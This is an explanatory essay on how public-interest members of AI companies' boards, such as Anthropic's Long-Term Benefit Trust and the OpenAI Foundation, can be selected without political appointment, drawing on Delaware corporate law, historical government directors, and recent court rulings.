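# Choosing public-interest members for an AI company's board without political appointment

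## What public-interest board members are and who chooses them

A public-interest member sits on a company's board, or on a separate body that elects the board, to weigh the company's effects on the public. Such a member has no financial stake in the company and does not represent its investors or employees. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have both given such people a role in controlling the company. The idea appeals to those who think decisions about powerful AI affect far more people than the shareholders but who do not want a government to run the companies. A practical problem is that whoever chooses these members gains some influence over them.

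A president, a minister or a legislature could choose public-interest board members, as they choose regulators and central bankers in many countries. This is political appointment, which covers selection, confirmation or removal by an elected official, a minister, or someone who answers to one. A designer who rules it out needs another selector, meaning a person or body with the final say over who fills a seat, and every other selector has interests of its own.

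### What a board does and who elects it

Directors are the members of the board that legally governs a company. In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* places a company's business under the direction of its board. According to a law textbook on Open Casebook, shareholders do not run the business. The State of Delaware, in *The Delaware Way*, lists the board's responsibilities as long-term plans and strategy, and hiring and firing executives. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, but otherwise shareholders influence the company mainly by electing directors.

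Shareholders normally elect the board, with votes in proportion to their shares. When thousands of investors each own a small stake, the sitting board usually proposes the candidates and the shareholders approve them, which gives management a good deal of influence over who is on the list. A founder or fund that holds most of the votes chooses the directors alone. Young companies negotiate board seats with their investors. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms insist on seats to reduce the risk of their investment.

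Many boards also have "independent directors", but they aren't necessarily public-interest members. Lin (2019) explains in *Beyond Beholden* that the conventional test of independence is whether a director has substantial past or present ties to the controlling shareholder. Who chose the director is not part of the test. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) point out in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* that a controlling shareholder normally decides whether independent directors get elected and whether they stay.

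According to *How to Control Controller Conflicts* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2025), a director who goes along with the controller is more likely to keep the seat and perhaps gain others, since controllers often give nominally independent directors posts at other firms they control. Gratitude also inclines directors to go along. The controller doesn't need to make threats, and a well-advised one would never give disloyalty as the reason for dropping a director.

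This is mostly an argument from incentives, and some evidence favours independent directors. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite a study that found less backdating of stock options (choosing an earlier date, when the share price was lower, to make the option worth more) at companies where most directors were independent. But most companies in the sample had no controlling shareholder, so the finding fits the view that independence works better when no single person controls reappointment. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose keeping the same qualifications for directors but changing who selects them. For many decisions involving a conflict of interest, they would rely on directors approved by a majority of the shareholders other than the controller. Those directors would still depend on investors for their seats.

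### Duties to the whole company

Directors have a legal duty to disregard who elected them. Morris James, in *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company*, traces the rule to a 1987 Delaware ruling and illustrates it with the takeover fight over Airgas, an industrial gas supplier. The hostile bidder won seats on the Airgas board for its nominees, who then sided with the other directors against the bid.

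On 30 April 2026, Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, restated in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* (2026) that "Delaware law does not generally recognize constituency directors" (quoted in Jenkins, 2026, *Fiduciary Duties*). Directors owe their duties to the company and to its stockholders as a body, and those who favour the investor that appointed them breach their duty of loyalty. *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Duties of Blockholder Directors* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that a director would otherwise be serving two masters. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned in September that several recent rulings expose such directors personally, and the stockholders who appoint them, to liability.

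So a selector cannot lawfully give a public-interest director orders, but the director cannot act as the public's delegate either. According to the law firm Cooley in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially. A director who voted to hold back a profitable AI system purely for the public's sake would therefore be in a weak legal position.

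The public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, removes this obstacle. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. The benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

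Courts do not police the balance very strictly, judging by the first written decision on a change of control at such a company, which the Court of Chancery issued on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had run short of cash and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders. The deal allowed them to raise their stake from about 25 percent to about 85 percent, and other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better offer. In a conventional company, the court would have asked whether the board's process was reasonably designed to get the best price. The court held that this test does not fit directors who must balance three interests, and it dismissed the claims against the directors. As Cooley explains, the statute protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would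 approve it.

People outside the company have even less legal recourse. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance directors strike, and at a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. When Anthropic closed its public offering on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), about 24,100 shares would have met the dollar figure. Someone harmed by an AI system who owned no stock could not bring such a suit.

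The form therefore allows directors to give weight to the public interest but barely requires them to. How a company uses that freedom depends mostly on who its directors are.

### Outsiders on the board, or outsiders who elect it

Shareholders' voting power normally depends on how much money they have invested, so putting public-interest members in control requires an exception. The usual tool is a special class of shares that carries particular voting rights and often no claim on profits. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give the holders of any class the right to elect one or more directors, and to give those directors more or fewer votes than other directors. Only the holders of that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause.

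A company can use this tool in two ways. It can make the outsiders directors, or it can give the special shares to a separate body of outsiders, here called trustees, who elect directors but do not sit on the board. Anthropic did the second with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose shares elect a majority of the board and carry no economic rights, according to Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds a similar position above its for-profit company.

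An outsider on the board reads the board's papers, questions the chief executive and votes on each decision. But outside directors can become too close to management, because they meet it regularly and depend on it for most of what they know, and two outsiders on a board of seven will lose any vote on which the other five agree. Trustees keep more distance from the company and, if they elect a majority of the board, can in time change the company's leadership. But the directors they elect owe loyalty to the company, so trustees cannot tell them how to vote on a particular product and can only replace them, probably after the vote. Trustees may also learn of problems late, which is presumably why Anthropic's charter gave its trustees advance notice of certain key board actions, a provision described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate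 Governance.

Having a separate body of trustees choose directors also adds a step, because one then has to ask who chose the trustees.

### The chain of selection

The most useful way to judge any arrangement for choosing public-interest board members is to ask, for each seat, who picks the member, who picks the selector, and who can change the selection rule.

Calder AI, an invented company, has seven directors. Its charter reserves one seat for a public-interest member, and a retired hospital administrator holds it. She owns no shares, has never worked for Calder and would pass any ordinary test of independence.

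A panel of three academics picked the administrator for the board. The president of the state university names all three and can replace them. The university's regents hire and dismiss the president, and the state's governor appoints the regents. No official has ever spoken to the administrator, but a governor who disliked her votes could still appoint new regents, who could hire a new president, who could name a new panel. That panel could decline to renew her when her term ran out, and the whole process might take six years.

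The seat also depends on a clause in Calder's charter, which the founder and the other six directors can together amend. The founder holds 55 percent of the votes and chose those six directors, so the founder could quickly abolish the seat. Someone who looked only at the panel of academics would miss both the governor's role and the founder's.

*Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* shows how a protected board seat can disappear. The second opinion in the case, of 11 May 2026 (Laster, 2026), sets out the facts as the plaintiffs allege them, which a court must accept at that stage. About eighty friends and family of a packaging company had invested early, in a share class with the right to name one director. The company could not change the class's rights without that director's vote. Three large funds later bought into the same class. Over the next two years the company amended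 the governing agreement five times without telling the early investors. It then approved a rescue financing in which the funds swapped their shares for better ones, and the ninth version of the agreement abolished both the protections and the seat. The director whom the class had named sat on the committee that recommended the financing. The early investors say they learned of the change when the company sent them the finished terms.

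### Four interests that can capture a seat

A body is captured when it comes to serve an interest it was meant to check or be independent of. Four interests have a motive to capture a public-interest seat and some means of doing so.

A ban on political appointment is aimed at government in particular. An official who can choose or dismiss directors can steer a company without passing a law or defending the decision in court. As Calder's governor shows, an official can have this power without being mentioned in the charter.

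Management and founders are closer to the board. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days, as Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter also named two people the staff wanted as directors. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back and one of those two, Bret Taylor, chaired a new board. Only one of the directors who had remained after the dismissal kept a seat. The old board clearly had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but employees who sided with him could make that power unusable.

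Investors have the best chance of gaining the right to choose directors when a company needs money. MPower was a public benefit corporation throughout, but its lenders obtained the right to convert their loans into shares and to name seven directors, a majority of the board.

The last interest is that of the outside members' own circle. People who choose their successors tend to choose people they know and agree with, and the body can drift far without outside pressure. Anthropic says its existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, which also leaves some room for management's influence.

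Closing one of these routes can widen another. Suppose Calder's lawyers notice the governor's influence and shut out the government by letting the panel choose its own successors. Three academics and their former students may then control the panel for thirty years. If the lawyers let shareholders dismiss the panel by a two-thirds vote, the founder, who already has 55 percent, needs only a few large funds to agree. If they give that power to employees instead, it goes to people the founder hires and promotes. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, and Calder's might do the same. Anthropic's structure is more elaborate, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as also letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

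A designer can still do better than Calder, mainly by dividing the powers to nominate, appoint, remove and amend so that no single interest holds them all. The first decision is how far to exclude government, because this rules out some selectors. The second is which of the remaining selectors to use: the sitting members themselves, a nominating commission or other outside institution, or the public, by ballot or by lot. Next come the rules on who may serve, followed by the length of terms, the filling of vacancies and the grounds for removal. The designer can then decide how many seats public-interest members should hold beside employee representatives. The last step, which Calder never took, is to make the arrangement hard for founders and investors to undo.

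## Deciding how far to keep government out

The governor in the Calder AI example never appointed a director but could influence who held the company's public-interest seat. A ban on political appointment therefore has to specify how much government involvement it allows. The table lists forms of involvement from strongest to weakest.

| Government's part | What an official can do | Political appointment? |
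|---|---|---|
| Appointing | Choose a member, and usually dismiss one | Yes |
| Confirming | Refuse a candidate whom someone else proposes | Yes |
| Holding a veto | Block a candidate, or block a decision of the company | Yes, if the veto covers candidates |
| Naming some selectors | Put people on the panel that picks members | Yes, if those people can fill or block a seat by themselves |
| Being consulted | Comment on candidates before the selector decides | No, if the selector is free to ignore the comments |
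| Supervising afterwards | Enforce the law against the company or its members | No, unless the supervisor can dismiss members |

If the official does nothing, a candidate who faces only a possible veto takes the seat, but one who needs confirmation does not. This is the main difference between the two powers, and it means a government that must confirm candidates can keep a seat empty for years just by failing to act.

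It is harder to classify an arrangement in which government names only some of the selectors. If a minister names one member of a seven-person panel, that member has one vote under majority rule but can block every candidate the minister dislikes if the panel must be unanimous. Even a minority without a veto can concern a court. In 2014, Germany's Constitutional Court capped state-affiliated members of a public broadcaster's governing bodies at one third.

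If a company that depends on government contracts consults officials about a candidate, it may treat their doubts as a refusal. Publishing the officials' comments would at least make the pressure visible. No company can opt out of government supervision, such as the oversight state attorneys general exercise over OpenAI's nonprofit.

A ban on political appointment still allows a government veto over the company's decisions, because a veto doesn't determine who sits on the board. Such a veto can give officials more control than a seat does, as it did at US Steel in 2025.

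### Presidential appointees on private boards

American presidents have appointed directors of private companies since the early nineteenth century, usually as a minority of the board. The record gives little reason to hope that a few public directors will change how a company behaves.

Congress chartered the Union Pacific in 1862 to build part of the first transcontinental railroad. Under an 1864 amendment, the president appointed five directors and the stockholders elected fifteen. According to *Reinventing the Government Corporation* (Froomkin, 1995), the government directors had to report to the Secretary of the Interior in addition to their ordinary duties as directors. The Supreme Court held in 1896 that they had the same powers as the other directors "and no more". By then, the railroad had bypassed the government directors by delegating all the board's authority to an executive committee.

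The government directors also did not prevent the railroad's best-known fraud. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *The Credit Mobilier Scandal* describes how Union Pacific directors hired a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, in which many of them owned shares, and which vastly overcharged the railroad. The government directors had five of the board's twenty votes, too few to stop the contracts. They could report directly to a cabinet member, but the public learned of the scheme from a newspaper in 1872.

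COMSAT, a private company that Congress set up to run communications satellites, had a more carefully designed board. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* gave it fifteen directors. Telephone and telegraph companies that owned stock elected six, the other stockholders elected six, and the president appointed three, with the Senate's consent, to staggered three-year terms. The president's appointees could decide a vote when the two groups of stockholder-elected directors opposed each other, but were outvoted whenever those groups agreed. Congress later changed the board's rules but kept the three presidential seats, according to the text of the act published by Japan's space agency, JAXA.

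There is little evidence that COMSAT's presidential directors changed its decisions. People worried more about what others would infer from the appointments. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) records doubts about whether the United States could disclaim responsibility for the company's conduct abroad when the president had appointed three of its directors. Small investors might also take the appointments as a sign that the government thought the shares a good buy. Appointing a presidential director to an AI company's board could raise both problems, and the government would take on some responsibility for the company without gaining control of it.

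Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, had five presidential appointees among its eighteen directors when Froomkin wrote. The company gave them a special stock plan to align their interests with the stockholders'. Froomkin points out that the plan may have led them to put stockholders ahead of the public. The appointees also did not make the company obedient to the president. When the Reagan administration considered cutting Fannie Mae's ties to the government, the company set up a political action committee to oppose the plan and bought more than $100,000 of newspaper advertisements.

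Giving presidential appointees a larger share of seats did not obviously help. For many years the president appointed seven of the twenty-one directors of Sallie Mae, a company that buys student loans. Investors assumed that the government would rescue Sallie Mae if it failed, so the company could borrow cheaply. Froomkin reports strong evidence that it passed none of the savings on to students.

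One explanation is that nobody told these directors what to do. Froomkin found very little law on the duties of presidential appointees, and none on what they should do when the public's interest conflicted with the stockholders'. He thinks they must have had some special duty to the public, because appointing them would otherwise have been pointless. Private directors also had reason to distrust colleagues who might report to the government. Froomkin cites a 1965 article by Herman Schwartz that describes private directors leaving government appointees out of meetings and failing to consult them on mergers, dividends and debt.

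### The golden share in US Steel

The US government got much more from US Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for $14.1 billion in 2025, the White House made its approval conditional on a "golden share" (Paoli, 2025). A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, control or a veto over certain decisions. Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems and France in Thales, but they are rare in the United States (Holland & Knight, 2025).

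The share entitles the president to appoint and remove one independent director. The law firm Cravath cites media reports that US Steel has three independent directors and that the government can also approve or reject the other two. According to the Butler Eagle, the share also lets the government veto closing or idling plants, moving production or jobs abroad, and changing the company's name or headquarters, among other actions. While Donald Trump is president, written consent for such actions must come from him or an official he designates, S&P Global reports.

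The government used this power within months. US Steel had told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would close in November 2025. AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company's chief executive that the administration wouldn't allow the closure. The company reversed its decision on 19 September.

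The government's director seems to have played no part in this. US Steel had named three American directors in July, but Kitco's *US Steel appoints three American board directors after Nippon deal* (2025) reported that it was unclear whether Trump had appointed any of them. Trump formally filled the government's seat on 20 November, when *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) named David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, for as long as he remains a government employee. The same letter put an under secretary of commerce in charge of the veto rights.

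Such a director may meet the company's definition of independence but still depends on the government. The veto changed a major business decision at a time when perhaps nobody from the government was on the board. A designer who wants to keep officials out should therefore examine consent rights as closely as board seats.

### The case for letting officials choose

Granite City is also an argument for political involvement. An elected president kept open a plant that its owner wanted to close, and people who disliked the decision could hold him responsible. Somebody has to decide whose idea of the public interest a public-interest member will apply. Voters at least have a say in choosing a president or a legislature, but they have none in choosing a panel of academics.

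Congress created some federally chartered corporations partly to keep an activity out of politics. Froomkin argues that this also removes the activity from democratic accountability. A self-financing company can then keep serving a favoured group long after the politicians who set it up have left office. The same criticism would apply to a privately designed board that controlled a very powerful AI system.

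The law professor Christopher Stone made the best-known proposal for public directors in his book *Where the Law Ends* (1975). He wanted a federal commission to nominate "general public directors" for the largest American corporations, with duties such as checking that the company obeyed the law and that bad news reached the board. Companies with a particular problem, such as repeatedly breaking the same law, would also have "special public directors". Giving directors specific duties addresses one of the main weaknesses of the appointees at Union Pacific and Fannie Mae, who had no defined job. Congress never adopted the plan.

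The democratic argument is good, but weaker for a board seat than for a law. Hardly anyone votes for a president because of who might join one company's board. A legislature debates a law in public and can apply it to every company. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* for stronger safeguards inside AI companies, but still considers democratic government oversight the better protection for the public.

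Officials can oversee AI companies without choosing their directors. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities up to thirty days before release. The proposal is modelled on FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think this kind of body could work, but they worry about its independence. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but there is still concern that conflicts of interest among the public governors can shift the board's priorities. Outside supervision still requires a way to choose trustworthy people to run the supervising body.

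### The government's other dealings with AI companies

The strongest objection to political appointment is that the government has too many other interests in an AI company. It regulates the company, buys from it and sometimes fights it in court.

*The Shareholder President*, a law review article on the government's purchase of 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, examines a similar conflict. In its hypothetical, a president has boasted about the government's stake in a chemical company, and the SEC begins to investigate a claim that the company hid evidence that its main product causes cancer. With an election coming, the president tells the SEC's chairman to drop the investigation or be fired. Appointing a director creates less of a financial motive than owning shares, but a president who has publicly vouched for a company's board would also be embarrassed by its failure.

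A milder version of this happened when the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development served for about a year on the board of Freddie Mac, another buyer of home loans, which the secretary's department regulated. Froomkin reports that the department issued no regulations affecting Freddie Mac because it feared they would be inappropriate while the secretary held both roles. Putting an official on the board therefore weakened public control of the company.

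The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government can be both an AI company's customer and its opponent. Anthropic wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The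 ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

A presidential appointee on Anthropic's board would have had a serious conflict of interest when the directors had to consider which uses of Claude to refuse the government and whether to sue the president's administration. Froomkin expected conflicts to be worst in this situation, when a government director learns company secrets about a contract or lawsuit with the government.

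The director could leave the room for those discussions, as directors with a conflict of interest often do. But military use and surveillance are among the decisions for which people most want a public-interest member, so a member who can't take part in them is not much use.

### When directors make a company part of the state

Giving the government too many board seats can also change a company's legal status. In the United States, constitutional rights such as free speech mostly bind the government, but a company that counts as part of the government has to respect them too.

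The leading case began when Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, sued the passenger railroad Amtrak for rejecting one because of its politics. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held in *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) that this declaration could not settle what constitutional rights citizens have against Amtrak. A corporation is part of the government for free-speech purposes if the government creates it by a special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met these conditions. When the Court reconsidered Amtrak's status in 2015, it again gave more weight to actual federal control than to Congress's label, as The United States Law Week (2015) reported.

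A company may still count as private if the government appoints most of its directors only temporarily. The government appointed most of the directors of Conrail, a freight railroad, but the Court had earlier treated it as private. The government was protecting its loans and would lose control once enough of the debt was repaid. Froomkin thinks the Court got this wrong, since those directors picked the managers and the government "really ran the railroad". His criticism is persuasive, so it would be risky to give the government a temporary majority and assume the company will still count as private.

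Froomkin reads the cases to mean that a minority of government directors does not by itself make a private company part of the state. An AI company that let a president name two of its seven directors would probably remain private. Its status would be less certain if officials controlled a majority of the board indefinitely. The company would not have been created by a special law, but courts might look at who ran it in practice. If they treated it as part of the government, users might be able to sue when a model refused to write political material, or demand a fair hearing before the company closed their accounts.

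### Why an independent agency may not be independent

A designer might hope to avoid politics by asking an independent agency to choose the members. Such agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), usually have several commissioners. The president appoints them, but the statutes that created the agencies usually allow the president to dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

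The Court had already limited protections against removal in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Congress had set up the accounting board, which oversees auditors, as a private nonprofit corporation. The SEC chose the board's members and could dismiss them only for cause, and the justices assumed that SEC commissioners had the same protection from the president. The Court held that two layers of protection left the president with too little control, and it struck down the one that covered the board's members. If Congress gives a selector government powers, calling it a private nonprofit does not free it from the president's control.

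On 29 June 2026 the Court went much further, ruling by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. The FTC exercises it by making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. The president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar agencies at will too.

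If the FTC chose an AI company's public-interest board members, the commissioners making the choice would answer to an elected official. That is political appointment as defined here, even if no president ever tried to influence the choice. The federal commission in Stone's plan would face the same problem today.

Congress could set up an agency that only chose directors, and argue that choosing them is not an exercise of executive power. The argument has some chance, because the Court did not define the limits of that power. But the majority said that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and imposing directors on a private company looks a lot like that.

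Voting rules offer some protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that needed at least one vote from the party out of power. But a president who could dismiss that party's commissioners might still prevent the agency from acting, which would leave the public-interest seat empty.

The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling based on the administration's failure to let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble its historical predecessors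 to keep the exemption. Choosing the directors of AI companies would be an odd new task for a central bank and might put the exemption at risk.

Federal judges are safer from dismissal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as offices without executive power. Presidents appoint judges but cannot fire them, so a judge who chose a board member would not be making a political appointment in the sense used here. Judges might well decline the job because it is so different from deciding cases.

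*Slaughter* concerns the president's power over executive officials, so it doesn't stop a private company from promising to dismiss its own trustees only for cause, the protection that the FTC's commissioners lost. Caputo proposed in 2024 that AI companies give their internal safety teams protection from dismissal, board approval of appointments, and a budget that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

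### Seats that Congress creates

Nearly everything so far assumes that the company chooses to have public-interest members. If Congress required them by statute, the founders and investors could not abolish the seats by amending the charter, but a later Congress could abolish them by changing the law. In the COMSAT act, Congress expressly reserved the right to repeal or change the act's terms at any time.

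A statute can also give the members a defined job and a right to information, which they, as a minority of directors, would otherwise have to negotiate with the rest of the board. Congress mostly neglected to do this for its earlier government directors. This would be fairly easy to fix, for example by guaranteeing the members a seat on every committee that makes decisions for the full board.

The more public power a statute gives to board members, the harder it becomes to keep them out of the president's control. Members whom nobody in government selects and who vote only on their own company's affairs look like private directors. If they could also enforce safety law against other companies, they would be exercising executive power, and the reasoning in *Slaughter* suggests that the president would need the power to dismiss them. Enforcement powers would also raise a problem under *Carter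 v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers and miners set wages and hours for others in their industry, because people with a private interest should not regulate their competitors. Froomkin doubts that the ruling has much force today, but it would be a reason to confine directors' powers to their own company.

Congress can create board seats without letting officials fill them. For twelve of COMSAT's fifteen seats, it specified who could vote and left the choice to the stockholders. A statute on AI companies could similarly leave the choice to a selector that has no stake in the company and does not answer to the government. Elected representatives would then decide whether public-interest members should exist and what they should do, but officials would not choose them.

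## Letting sitting members choose their successors

Public-interest members who choose their own successors depend on neither the government nor the investors for their seats. When a seat opens, the remaining members pick someone to fill it. Many American hospitals and other nonprofits choose their boards through this kind of self-selection, which the legal literature calls co-optation. Anthropic and OpenAI both use it for the body at the top of their structures.

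### How Anthropic's trust fills its seats

Someone else has to choose the first members before sitting members can choose their successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. The company had planned for a body of outsiders since 2021, when its early investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would not elect a director until 2023. Anthropic reworked the legal structure in the meantime.

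The trustees elect all later trustees by a vote among themselves. Each serves a one-year term, so they also regularly reconsider one another.

The trustees' main power is to elect directors. At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held jointly by the company's seven co-founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote for the other three.

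The trust has a majority of one, so it can lose control of the board through a single empty seat. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026. The trustees had still not replaced him on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), listed who held each seat. The trust and the stockholders then had three directors each, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie. Trustees who are slow to agree on a director may therefore hand control to management unintentionally.

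Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which is exempt from the usual requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes how Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The trustees can still elect whomever they like to their four seats.

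### What the company can say about new trustees

The company kept a formal role in choosing trustees. The lawyers who designed the trust explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. As they describe it, the trustees can still appoint someone the directors or chief executive object to.

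In practice the company probably has more influence than that. The trustees depend on it for information, which it can withhold for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data. The consultation is also somewhat circular. The trustees elect four of the directors, then ask those four and the founders' directors what they think of the next trustee. Everyone involved either chose another participant or was chosen by one. People who get on well could easily settle on someone nobody outside the group would have suggested.

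For the trust's first three years, outsiders could not read its detailed rules. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October 2026. Four days later Anthropic filed to go public, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the trust and founder agreements among the public exhibits. A "Voting Agreement" may still be missing. According to loops, the company's earlier charter mentioned this agreement, which might commit the trust to choosing directors in certain ways. Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement but nothing with that title.

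How the trustees apply the rules is not public. When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointments of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January and Ben Bernanke in July, it did not say who else the trustees had considered, how they had voted, or what the company had told them. It would be most useful to know whether the trustees have ever appointed someone the company opposed, or dropped someone because the company objected. Anthropic could publish this with each appointment without embarrassing the unsuccessful candidates.

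### The foundation above OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of the for-profit company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The foundation controls the company through its sole power to appoint directors, as reported by Delaware News (2025), which carries state government announcements. It can also remove directors, while Microsoft and the other investors do not elect any.

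The foundation has no stockholders to elect its board, so its directors fill vacancies themselves, as is normal for nonprofits without voting members. But in November 2023, the old board agreed to be replaced only after staff threatened to leave. The independence of a board that chooses its own successors depends on how independent the directors are when they choose.

The two boards also consist largely of the same people. One exception seems to be Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who heads the foundation's safety and security committee. The 2025 arrangements let him attend the company's board meetings and receive all the safety and security information its directors get, which he would probably not need if he were a director himself.

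Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the foundation's power to dismiss company directors. They would have to dismiss themselves or colleagues they serve with on both boards, while Anthropic's trustees can replace a director without losing anything themselves. But sitting on both boards lets the foundation's directors know what the company is doing, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask.

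The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a weak counterexample because it did not last.

### What the attorneys general required

State attorneys general supervise charities, partly to make sure that money given for a public purpose is used for that purpose. OpenAI therefore had to deal with two elected attorneys general when it reorganised its business: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters.

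The two attorneys general influenced the plan well before it was final. OpenAI had announced a change of structure in December 2024. The following May, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta's office that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision its board had made after consulting civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The nonprofit signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that October, and Jennings said in a statement that she did not object.

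Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring, counts twenty concessions in the two documents. Under the one it considers most important, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is much stricter than the balancing that the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation.

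A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists other undertakings that protect the foundation's position: its exclusive authority over the company's board, its continued access to OpenAI's research and intellectual property, and advance notice to Jennings of any major change in governance. The foundation can also halt the release of a model. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Because the group opposed the deal, its assessment is good evidence that the supervision achieved something.

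### Why supervision is not appointment

Jennings and Bonta are elected politicians who changed how one of the most important AI companies is run. It may seem odd to accept their influence while ruling out political appointment.

An official who appoints directors can drop one for an inconvenient vote without explaining why. To act against a charity, an attorney general has to point to a legal duty it has broken or a transaction that would harm its purpose, and the charity can dispute this in court. In some states an attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director for serious misconduct, but a judge decides, and the attorney general does not name the replacement. A foundation director therefore does not lose the seat just for annoying the governor of California.

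Supervision can still turn into something close to appointment. Both officials had a great deal of leverage because OpenAI wanted to complete its restructuring. If either had demanded a particular director's resignation as a condition of not objecting, that would in effect have been removal by an elected official. The terms about Kolter come fairly close to this because they concern a named person, although he already headed the committee. A strict charter could forbid the body to accept any supervisor's condition about who holds a seat.

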